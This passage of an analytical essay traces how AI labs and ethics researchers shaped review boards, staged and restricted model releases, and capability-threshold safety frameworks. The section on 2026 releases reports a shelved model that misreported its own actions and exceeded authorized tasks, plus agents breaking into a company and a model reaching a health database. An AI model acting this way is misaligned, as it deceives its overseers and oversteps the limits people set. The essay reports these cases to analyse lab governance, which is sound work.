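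Reviewers sometimes advise against restricting a release. When DeepMind consulted outside experts about AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, they recommended keeping some predictions in the release, and DeepMind agreed. The Next Web (2023) reports that low confidence in a predicted structure turned out to be a useful sign that a protein is naturally disordered.

OpenAI separates advice from decisions. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff examines reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation that OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the process and, since September 2024, has had the authority to delay a release.

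Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. They had to inform the board, and staff could report violations anonymously. Sharing the decision gave the officer more influence than an adviser has, but the officer was still an employee of the company whose product was under review. Raji and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in the internal auditors they propose, who necessarily share an interest with the people they audit.

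The Deployment Safety Board is unusual because two companies share it. Microsoft and OpenAI set it up to approve major releases of OpenAI's models, so in principle each could restrain the other. But the right of approval is of little use if one company can proceed without it, as Microsoft did in late 2022 when it tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's prior approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it.

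| Body | Trigger | Reviewers | Main evidence | Power to stop | Publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Responsible Innovation team, 2018 to 2024 | A project that may conflict with the AI Principles | Ethics, human rights and user research specialists | Product plans and outputs | Unclear | Yearly totals |
| Microsoft's sensitive-uses review | Effects on life opportunities, injury or human rights | Office of Responsible AI | Description of the intended use | Has led to refusals and conditions | Yearly totals and some cases |
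| DeepMind's two councils | High-impact work; extreme risks | Executives and senior scientists | Early-warning tests | Launch promised only with safeguards | Summaries of tests |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | A possible capability threshold | Senior staff | Capability and safeguard reports | Recommends; leadership decides | Summaries in system cards |
| Anthropic's officer, 2024 policy | A possible capability threshold | Officer and chief executive | Capability and safeguard reports | Joint approval needed | Summaries of reports |
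| Deployment Safety Board | A major release of an OpenAI model | Staff of both companies | Largely undisclosed | Approval needed, not always sought | No regular record |

### Two projects under both kinds of review

Raji and colleagues apply their audit to a smile detector. A photo company wants booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. At the scoping stage, the worst outcome appears to be a disappointed customer. Mapping then reveals that failures would mostly affect people who smile differently, such as some autistic people and people from cultures with other norms for photographs. The datasheet for the training photographs shows that 78 percent of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under, and tests confirm that the detector works worse for some groups. The auditors suggest training it on more varied faces, asking each customer's permission, and leaving the automatic trigger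 off by default.

In the example, Raji and colleagues report that 86 percent of the faces in this collection of celebrity photographs are darker-skinned and 14 percent are lighter-skinned. These figures are probably swapped. An auditor who relied on the paperwork could collect more photographs of the wrong group, so the testing stage matters even when the documents are complete.

The photo booth would never reach a safety review, because a smile detector comes nowhere near a capability threshold. Neither does face recognition for the police. A wrongful arrest can ruin a person's life, but it is not the kind of severe harm that OpenAI and Anthropic designed their thresholds to detect. Microsoft's reviewers caught the Californian contract because they asked who would use the software and on whom.

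A coding assistant that a lab plans to sell might also be able to find unknown flaws in other people's software and write programs to exploit them. Safety reviewers would test the model with its safeguards off and compare the result with a threshold. They might then require filters for hacking requests and better protection against theft of the model before anyone outside the company could use it.

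An ethics audit might miss a dangerous ability that no earlier product had. Raji and colleagues do ask designers to anticipate foreseeable misuse, but their auditors build the list of failures from known problems, interviews and similar products, so they may never test for a new ability. Raji and colleagues also point out that the same algorithm carries different risks when it identifies cats and when it identifies tumors. But the intended use is a poor guide to the risks of a general-purpose model, because its most dangerous use may be one that nobody intended.

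The audit's risk ratings could hide the problem too. A company that combines likelihood and severity into a single rating of "high", "mid" or "low" may rate an unlikely disaster the same as a frequent nuisance. Safety frameworks avoid this by requiring safeguards once a model has a dangerous capability, even if nobody can estimate how likely an attack is.

The safety review would also miss some problems. Suppose the filter for hacking requests also blocks legitimate security work, and does so more often when people write in Hindi than in English. Or suppose the model's users flood small volunteer projects with automated bug reports. A test of the model's capabilities would reveal neither problem, but reviewers doing an ethics audit would ask early on who was likely to be affected. A company that sells both face analysis and coding models needs both kinds of review.

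### Shared features and their origins

The safety side has the earlier claim to the idea of an AI review board, based on news reports that Google agreed to set up an AI ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014. Google never published the members' names or any decisions, so there is little evidence that this board did anything. The public record of actual reviews starts earlier on the ethics side, in 2018, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks for catastrophic risk in 2023.

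Being earlier does not prove influence, and much of the resemblance is more simply explained by both kinds of reviewer taking ideas from older safety-critical industries. Raji and colleagues described adversarial testing as a method from privacy and security work, which is also where the labs' red teams come from. Thresholds were ordinary practice in safety engineering before the labs applied them to AI, so the 2020 paper's suggestion that ethics could use them is weak evidence that safety researchers got the idea from ethics researchers.

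Ethics reviews and safety reviews show some borrowing from each other's fields. DeepMind's main council judges projects by Google's AI Principles, whose original objectives included avoiding unfair bias, a central concern of the AI ethics community. In the other direction, Raji and colleagues cite a paper on AI safety when they discuss how conditions after release can differ from those in training, a problem that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also lists. One citation suggests only a small influence, but it shows that people designing ethics reviews were reading at least some safety research.

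### The NeurIPS impact statement

Researchers from both communities worked on peer review, a form of review outside the companies. In March 2018 Brent Hecht and other computer scientists proposed that peer reviewers expect authors to discuss the likely negative effects of their work as well as the positive ones. Hecht studies how people interact with computers, so the proposal doesn't belong neatly to either community.

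NeurIPS adopted a version of the idea in 2020 and required every paper to include a broader impact statement. Reviewers could also flag papers that might create or reinforce unfair bias, or whose primary purpose was harm or injury. Both phrases closely resemble wording in Google's 2018 AI Principles, though NeurIPS did not name a source for them.

Many authors had never written such a statement. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues published a guide that May. Her co-authors included Carina Prunkl, an AI ethicist, and Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at DeepMind. They advised authors to focus on impacts that were significant, neglected and tractable. Effective altruists use the same three tests to choose causes, so this is fairly clear evidence that the safety community influenced a practice it had not proposed.

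The results were mixed. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos studied a sample of 300 statements and found that authors varied widely in how specific they were and in whom they expected to deal with any harm. In 2022, Ashurst and other colleagues compiled the statements from all the conference's papers and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance. By then NeurIPS had replaced the mandatory statement with a checklist, in which authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions about their paper. In 2020, Raji and colleagues had warned that yes-or-no questions tempt people to tick boxes without thinking.

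The statement made many lab employees write about harms at least once. But authors wrote it after finishing the research, so unlike an internal review, it could not change a project that was still under way.

### Moving and closing the review teams

The designers of Google's audit were among the first to learn that they had little protection. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. The company dismissed Mitchell two months later. In the same month it put its responsible-AI teams under a single executive, Marian Croak. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) describes this change as an attempt to stabilize the teams. Samy Bengio, a research manager whom the ethics team regarded as an ally, resigned in April 2021. In BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes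 Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, Google replied that it had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and more than 200 publications in the past year, but those figures don't show whether a critic inside the company could keep her job.

Gennai left her role in January 2024, and Google split up her team of reviewers. *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* (Chen, 2024) reports that about 90 percent of the team moved to trust and safety. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. In April, Google also moved the responsible-AI teams from its research division into DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* says the move was meant to bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled".

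In August 2026 Google announced a move in the opposite direction, telling staff that DeepMind's AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people would join global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (Drecksler, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report based on the internal email. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) dates the reorganization to early September. The team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users, so the move concerns both communities' work.

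Staff told managers that they would lose independence and see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them influence safety across its products. That is a reasonable aim, but if being near the model builders helped reviewers in 2024, moving reviewers away in 2026 presumably hinders their work. The reviewers in 2024 and 2026 may not be the same people, since Google has reorganized the teams several times.

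Reviewers may still be independent in the new location. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* notes that Gennai's team was also part of global affairs. The team did its 500 reviews from there. Distance from the product teams can even make it easier to say no to them. Losing access is probably the greater risk. An ethics reviewer can learn a lot from a product plan, but someone testing for weapons risks needs the model itself, early enough for the results to matter.

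Other companies have closed ethics or safety teams. Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in March 2023 during wider layoffs, though it kept the Office of Responsible AI. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That October, OpenAI also closed a group that advised on readiness for advanced AI. In each case the company kept its formal review process but lost specialists who might have given reviewers evidence or raised objections.

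## Release: decisions to withhold, stage or restrict a model

A review matters most when it leads a company to withhold a model. Companies have done this for reasons that came from both ethics and existential-safety researchers, and the ethics cases are slightly older. Google declined to sell general face recognition in December 2018, two months before OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2.

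### Gender Shades and face recognition

The best-known evidence against face analysis software comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a person's gender from a photograph. The audit used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The table gives the percentage of each group that each product misclassified.

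| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Photographs of darker-skinned women made up only 21.3 percent of the total but accounted for about 70 percent of Microsoft's mistakes. The error rate for these photographs was 20.8 percent, which contributed 4.4 points (0.213 × 20.8) to Microsoft's overall error rate of 6.3 percent.

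The European photographs tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore separately analyzed the South African photographs, which were consistent and showed members with a wide range of skin types. All of Microsoft's errors in that set were on darker-skinned women.

The companies could fix much of this. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published a second audit in January 2019, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5 percent and IBM's to about 17 percent. Amazon's product, which the first audit had not covered, had an error rate of about 31 percent for the same group. Amazon objected that guessing someone's gender is different from identifying them, which is what the police want to do. This is correct, but at the end of 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found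 that many identification programs also produced far more false matches for some racial groups than for others.

Google made its decision between the two audits. Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, wrote that Google Cloud would not offer general-purpose face recognition "before working through important technology and policy questions". According to Biometric Update, he acknowledged that the technology could help find missing persons but wanted to avoid "abuse and harmful outcomes" and keep the product in line with Google's principles. Bloomberg described a rare consensus at the time among researchers, activists and lawmakers that face recognition could be biased and support mass surveillance. Civil liberties groups had helped create that consensus. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of every member of Congress through Amazon's software, which wrongly matched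 28 of them to police mugshots.

Google also had commercial reasons to take this position. Walker contrasted his company with "some other companies", which Fox News read as a probable jab at Amazon, which was already selling face recognition to the police. Google had less to lose, since it had no public gender classifier to test at the time of the first audit, according to *Gender Shades*. Microsoft, which had a product on the market, asked governments to regulate the technology in the same month as Walker's statement, as NDTV notes.

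The larger withdrawals came in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Within four days, three companies changed their policies:

- IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition and opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling.
- Amazon stopped police use of its product for one year, to give Congress time to legislate, and later extended the ban indefinitely.
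- Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

*Gender Shades* was more than two years old by then, so the protests can explain the timing but the audit cannot. However, the protesters were demanding changes in policing, and the earlier research had made face recognition an obvious thing for a technology company to give up. The ethics researchers, civil liberties groups and protesters probably all deserve some credit, much as they would in the bus case.

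The promises were also narrower than they sounded. Amazon's and Microsoft's restrictions covered only sales to the police. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract with the British government for a biometrics platform that would include face matching. IBM considered the contract compatible with its promise because the platform was not for mass surveillance.

### GPT-2's staged release

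On February 14, 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. On familiar topics it wrote a reasonable passage about half the time, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset.

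OpenAI said it was worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. It also quoted its Charter, the 2018 statement of its mission, in which it had predicted that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". The Charter is mainly about artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and GPT-2 was far from meeting that definition. OpenAI presented its decision as an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

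In May the company turned the experiment into a staged release and let outside partners examine the largest versions early. The table shows the four stages, with OpenAI's corrected parameter counts (it first gave the smaller three as 117, 345 and 762 million). The last column shows readers' average credibility rating for each model's news stories in a survey by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University.

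| Parameters | Published in 2019 | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | Not in the comparison |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

Before each step, OpenAI weighed how easily people could get coherent text from the next model, how soon others would build something similar, and whether anyone was misusing the models already out. In the Cornell survey, credibility rose by 0.65 points from the second model to the third, but by only 0.19 in the last step, which doubled the model's size. So a propagandist who already had the August model would have gained little from the November one. But in an earlier part of the Cornell work, 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles.

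OpenAI also built a detector that recognized text from the largest GPT-2 model about 95 percent of the time, but said this was not accurate enough to rely on alone. For example, if 1,000 of 100,000 posts came from GPT-2 and the detector erred on 5 percent of posts of either kind, it would catch 950 of the GPT-2 posts but also flag 4,950 that people wrote. About 84 percent of the posts it flagged would therefore be human-written.

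Other partners looked at deliberate misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism trained the model further on the writings of white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists, and found that it could produce propaganda for each ideology. Their work did not show that any extremists were using it this way. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

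OpenAI tested how GPT-2 associated words with gender, race and religion, and found, for instance, that it tended to connect "criminal" with men and "God" with Christianity. OpenAI reported in the model card that the two largest versions showed no statistically significant difference on these tests. It had named biased language as a reason for holding GPT-2 back, but releasing the model in stages by size could do little about bias if the smaller versions had the same problem. The months between stages could help only if someone used them to study the bias or warn users about it.

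A staged release also depends on nobody else building the model in the meantime. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes how an undergraduate, Connor Leahy, reproduced GPT-2 but decided not to publish his version after talking to OpenAI and others. In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University published their own full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, so OpenAI delayed public access to such a model by about six months rather than the nine it took to release its own.

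Even so, some developers copied the practice. Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing models, held back the large version of a dialogue system built on GPT-2. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI did the same with GROVER, a similar text generator, as OpenAI recorded in its six-month update. Neither group belonged to the existential-safety community, so OpenAI had some influence outside it.

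### The charge of hype

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, told Axios that "we're still very far away from the risks" (*Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, 2019). She also accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait, according to an essay republished by Zeus News. EFF, a digital rights group, took no position on the decision to withhold the model but criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

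KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) sets out the cynical theory in more detail. If OpenAI knew that reporters would rather cover a dangerous AI than a somewhat better one, withholding the model was an easy way to become famous and make its safety work look valuable. OpenAI had let journalists try the model before the public could.

Sam Bowman, a New York University professor whom OpenAI had thanked for comments on a draft of its announcement, made a different criticism. He called the decision a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed other researchers without making anyone safer in the long run. GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of an earlier model, so a competent group with enough money could copy it.

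According to Axios, OpenAI replied that this was exactly why it had raised the alarm, since people needed time to prepare if copying was easy. OpenAI researchers Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage said in a discussion covered by VentureBeat that they were being cautious because they weren't highly confident that people would use the model for more good than harm. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision on the more general ground that researchers have to start considering the effects of what they release. Jeremy Howard of Fast.ai thought OpenAI had done the right thing but communicated it poorly.

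Howard's view has held up best. Publicity alone would not explain why OpenAI spent another nine months on surveys, detectors and outside partnerships, which attracted far less attention than the original announcement. Nor would commercial secrecy, because OpenAI eventually released the full model. But the critics were closer to the truth about how dangerous GPT-2 was. The full model has been public since 2019, and nobody has tied a major disinformation campaign to it. The best argument for the delay was that OpenAI could practice on a weak model before it had a dangerous one. OpenAI said something like this at the time, but less prominently than it warned about the model's risks.

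### Was it a safety practice or an ethics practice?

The harms that OpenAI listed were fake news, impersonation, abuse and bias, all of which would have fit in a FAccT paper. None of them required an AI that escapes human control. VentureBeat also connected the decision to a year of discussion about bias and ethics, in which researchers had increasingly asked one another to think about the effects of their work.

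The people and reasoning behind the GPT-2 decision came mostly from the existential-safety community. Dario Amodei, lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, helped write the announcement, as did Brundage and Jack Clark. A year earlier, all three had helped write a report on malicious uses of AI with researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford. That report urged the field to reconsider how openly it should publish risky work. Shevlane also begins his account of the lead-up to the GPT-2 decision with the malicious use of AI. The passage from the Charter makes most sense as preparation for much more capable systems.

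OpenAI drew on precedents from other fields for holding research back. It called the release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means telling a vendor about a flaw before telling the public. OpenAI also pointed to long debates in biotechnology about publication.

On balance, GPT-2's staged release was a safety practice aimed at harms that both communities cared about. It is hard to see who else would have started it in early 2019. Google had published its language model BERT without staging a few months earlier, although BERT was not built to write long passages and so was less useful to a propagandist.

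### From staged release to structured access

OpenAI never published its next model, GPT-3, in the same way. From June 2020, approved customers could send text to OpenAI's computers and get the model's reply, but could not download the model. Shevlane later called this kind of arrangement structured access. Developers can't take back a model's weights (the values of its parameters) once they publish them, but if they keep the weights, they can filter requests, watch for abuse, close a customer's account and change the rules when a new problem appears.

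OpenAI gave three reasons for the change. Selling access would pay for its research, the model was too large for most small businesses to run themselves, and controlled access would make it easier to respond to misuse. Only the last concerned safety. In September 2020 OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive license to GPT-3. Because the arrangement suited OpenAI's business so well, GPT-3 is poor evidence of what the company would have done for safety alone.

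Restricting access also harms people with legitimate uses for a model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that open language models can help speakers of languages with too few texts to train a model from scratch. It also warns that outside auditors may hesitate to publish unflattering results if the developer can cut off their access. It proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets to test a model early. No lab has handed that decision to an independent board.

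Structured access also fails if the weights get out. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, describes one such case in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In 2022 Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted computers, and planned to release the weights later. Somebody leaked them after 12 days. Solaiman notes that serious research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

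That same year Google withheld its image generator, Imagen, for reasons that came largely from fairness research. Google's researchers announced the model in May 2022 but released neither the code nor a public demonstration. They had trained it partly on LAION-400M, a large collection of images from the web that included pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In their tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions with Western gender stereotypes. The researchers also mentioned the risk of misuse. About a year later, Google began to offer Imagen to business customers through its cloud service.

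Imagen matters for dividing credit between the two groups because it was a general-purpose generator, like GPT-2, and the objection concerned its training data and which people it depicted. Researchers with these concerns could evidently persuade a large company to hold back a leading model while OpenAI was already letting selected users try a competing one. Google might have been less cautious in 2022 if OpenAI had not set an example in 2019, but Google's reasons don't depend on that example.

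### How a capability threshold triggers a safeguard

With GPT-2 and Imagen, researchers built a model and then decided what to do with it. In a frontier safety framework, the developer makes part of that decision beforehand. Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The details differ, but the process usually has five steps:

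1. The developer names a threat, such as a terrorist making a biological weapon, and describes what a model would have to be able to do to increase it substantially.
2. It decides which safeguards a model with that ability would need.
3. It tests each new model, generally with safeguards switched off, and tries to get the best performance out of it.
4. It judges whether the model has reached the threshold or is too close for the developer to rule it out.
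5. If so, it puts the safeguards in place before release. If they aren't ready, it is supposed to wait.

The tests are imperfect, and users may find ways to get more out of a model than its developer did, so a careful developer leaves a margin. A lab that considers a model dangerous once it can complete half of a set of difficult hacking tasks might start preparing safeguards at 30 percent, in case its testers missed something or the next version improves quickly. These numbers are invented, and real thresholds are usually written in words, which leave more room for judgment.

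Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is an example of this process. The company could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It therefore applied its stricter set of protections, although it had not established that the model had this ability. The protections included filters for dangerous weapons questions and tighter security against theft of the weights. Anthropic announced them and released the model on the same day. The threshold therefore changed the conditions of the release, with no publicly visible delay.

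Weak tests favor release if a developer must add safeguards only when it has shown that a model is dangerous, but they count against release if it must add safeguards unless it can show that the model is safe enough. Askell and Brundage had used the second kind of reasoning for GPT-2, which they withheld because they were not confident that it would do more good than harm.

These policies weaken when their requirements depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The critic Gary Marcus told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI was signaling that none of its safety statements was "carved in stone", and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, spoke of a race to the bottom.

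OpenAI's reasoning has some merit, because withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already available elsewhere. Bowman had made the same point about GPT-2. But this reasoning lets each company wait for another to release such a model first, and the companies that wrote these policies compete with each other.

Anthropic made a similar retreat on development. Its original policy committed it to pause training if a model's abilities got ahead of its safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. As with Google's weapons ban, the company withdrew the promise before outsiders had seen it tested. The pledge was the most demanding commitment that the existential-safety community had obtained from a leading lab, so its removal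 takes away much of the influence the community could claim.

### Restricted releases in 2026

Labs still restricted some releases. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. These organizations were meant to repair their own systems before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic went further with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, splitting the release of a single model by user.

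OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra, which it classed as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and the company limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

These restrictions differ from the one on GPT-2, which at any given time was the same for almost everybody outside a few partnerships. Finding security flaws helps both those who want to fix them and those who want to exploit them, so a developer cannot remove the danger without removing much of the value. Giving defenders a head start is an old custom in computer security. The labs looked for these abilities because of thresholds supplied by the safety community, but a security engineer would probably have recommended much the same restrictions.

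On September 28, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also exceeded its authorized tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on how it described its work to users.

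Of all these cases, this one is closest to the existential-safety community's own concerns. OpenAI objected to the model's own behavior, specifically deception and disregard for human authority, which alignment researchers had been warning about for years. With GPT-2, OpenAI had been concerned about what users might do with the model, and with Imagen, Google had been concerned about whom the model might misrepresent.

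There are other explanations, though. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work, so the same tests could have stopped the release on grounds of quality. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July and an experimental model gained access to an Australian health database. Another incident involving a model known to be deceptive would have been very hard to defend to a court or a regulator. OpenAI also had other products to sell. It had added two models to the GPT-6 line the week before and promised more soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

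However, the announcement came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a company would most like to have a new model to show. A firm that cared only about appearances could have said the model needed more work. Safety staff probably had a real influence on the decision, but the summer's incidents likely made it much easier for them to prevail.

It is less clear who made the decision. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers that year's events the most significant test yet of the board committee that can delay OpenAI's releases. But neither Rai nor Israel National News says the committee made the decision, so management could equally have made it.

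OpenAI has changed how it justifies releasing models gradually. Index.vn counts 12 mentions of artificial general intelligence in the company's Charter and two in the principles it published in April 2026. The new document describes "iterative deployment", on the theory that society has to come to terms with each level of AI capability in turn. The need for time to adapt was a reason to hold GPT-2 back in 2019, but it is now also a reason to keep releasing models, because people can't get used to something they haven't been able to try.

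### Secrecy, cost and legal exposure

The decisions look less alike when their length and results stand next to the stated reasons.

| Decision | Stated reason | Made or announced by | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, face recognition, 2018 | Abuse and open policy questions | Head of global affairs | No end date | Later sold celebrity recognition to approved media customers |
| OpenAI, GPT-2, 2019 | Fake, biased or abusive text | Research and policy staff | Nine months | Outsiders copied it; OpenAI published it in full |
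| IBM, face recognition, 2020 | Surveillance and racial profiling | Chief executive | No end date | Later took a British biometrics contract |
| Amazon, police use, 2020 | Time for Congress to act | Company statement | One year, then indefinite | No federal law followed |
| Microsoft, police sales, 2020 | No national law | President | Until there is a law | No federal law followed |
| OpenAI, GPT-3, 2020 | Revenue, cost of running it, misuse | Company statement | Waiting list until late 2021 | Paid access became the usual form of release |
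| Google, Imagen, 2022 | Stereotypes, training data, misuse | Research team | About a year | Sold to business customers |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, 2026 | Cyberattacks | Company statement | No fixed date | Vetted access to later models too |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Deception, exceeding permission | Head of safety systems explained it | Unknown | Older models stayed on sale |

Commercial secrecy explains the restrictions on GPT-3 well but those on GPT-2 poorly. It explains little about face recognition, where the companies gave up sales instead of protecting them. It may partly explain why Google withheld Imagen's code, since publishing it would have helped competitors. But Google published a paper on how Imagen worked, and over the following months other companies won the users that Imagen might have had.

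Legal exposure matters most for face recognition. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their biometric data without consent, and Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $650 million to settle such a case. IBM was sued in January of that year over a collection of photographs it had published to help developers reduce bias. The lawsuits gave IBM a reason unrelated to police violence to leave the face recognition business. They are a weaker explanation for the decisions by Amazon and Microsoft, which stopped selling to the police but kept their other customers.

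In all these cases, a decision is better evidence of conviction if the developer gave up more by making it. Google gave up a product it was not yet selling, and IBM was a minor supplier. Restricting Mythos Preview presumably saved Anthropic some scarce computing power, and limiting a model to selected organizations also attracts attention, so the old charge of hype applies here as well. The decisions on GPT-6.1 Astra and Imagen are better evidence because their developers probably gave up more.

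### What each community can claim

The existential-safety community's strongest claim as a source of lab norms is to the staged release of research models and to capability thresholds for catastrophic harm. People from that community wrote the arguments for holding models back, made the decision on GPT-2 and later designed the threshold frameworks. Amodei and Clark, who both worked on the GPT-2 announcement, later helped found Anthropic, which published the first such framework. Nothing in the face recognition cases resembles a rule, set before a model is built, that ties a test result to a safeguard. The ethics community might eventually have developed such a rule, since Raji and colleagues considered something similar for audits, but the safety community developed this one.

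The existential-safety community cannot claim to have invented the practice of withholding AI for fear of harm. Axios wrote in 2019 that OpenAI was the first major research group known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons, which may be right if it covers only research results. But Google had already declined to offer a whole category of product because of possible abuse, citing its own principles, and there is no sign that anyone worried about catastrophe was involved. The ethics community can't claim sole invention either. In 2011, three years before the first fairness workshop at NeurIPS, Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said the company had built face recognition for mobile phones and withheld it because people could use it in very bad ways. The worry was about privacy and stalking, risks that people could recognize without help from a research community.

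## What developers now report, and what the law requires

Companies release nearly all their models, usually with some documentation, and researchers have begun to audit that documentation in bulk. Comparing the 2018 template with recent system cards suggests that the labs kept the format AI ethics researchers gave them but dropped much of the content those researchers wanted. Researchers can use the audits to test this idea, but they need to count the documents and judge their contents separately, because documentation can become more common while its average quality falls.

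### How much developers report about social impacts

A social-impact evaluation tests or reports on bias, unequal performance, privacy, environmental impact, labor or a similar effect. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest audit of these evaluations in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They scored what developers published with 186 model releases, plus 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. For each of their seven topics, the table shows how many releases had no information and how many results from outsiders they found.

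| Topic | Releases with nothing reported | Results from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and content moderation labor | 92% | 0 |

A release scored 0 on a topic if the developer reported no evaluation and 1 if it mentioned the subject only vaguely, such as by saying that it checks for bias. A concrete result with little explanation, such as a percentage on a named benchmark, scored 2. A score of 3 required enough detail about the method for a reader to understand the result. For environmental and financial costs, naming the hardware and training time was enough for a 1. When two people scored the same item, they gave the same score 85 percent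 of the time. The scale measures only how fully developers describe a test, so a bad test scores 3 if its description is thorough.

Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The gap is real, but the two averages are not quite comparable. Every release received a score on all seven topics, so any topic the developer left out counted as a zero. Outsiders received scores only for what they had tested, so a university team that studied stereotypes did not get zeros for the other six topics. The release reports account for 1,302 scores (186 × 7), and 873 of those are zeros. The remaining scores average about 1.7. Roughly half of the gap therefore comes from topics that developers skipped, and the other half from thinner descriptions of the topics they covered. Even comparing 1.7 with 2.64 is a little unfair to the companies, since an academic paper about an evaluation exists mainly to describe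 it.

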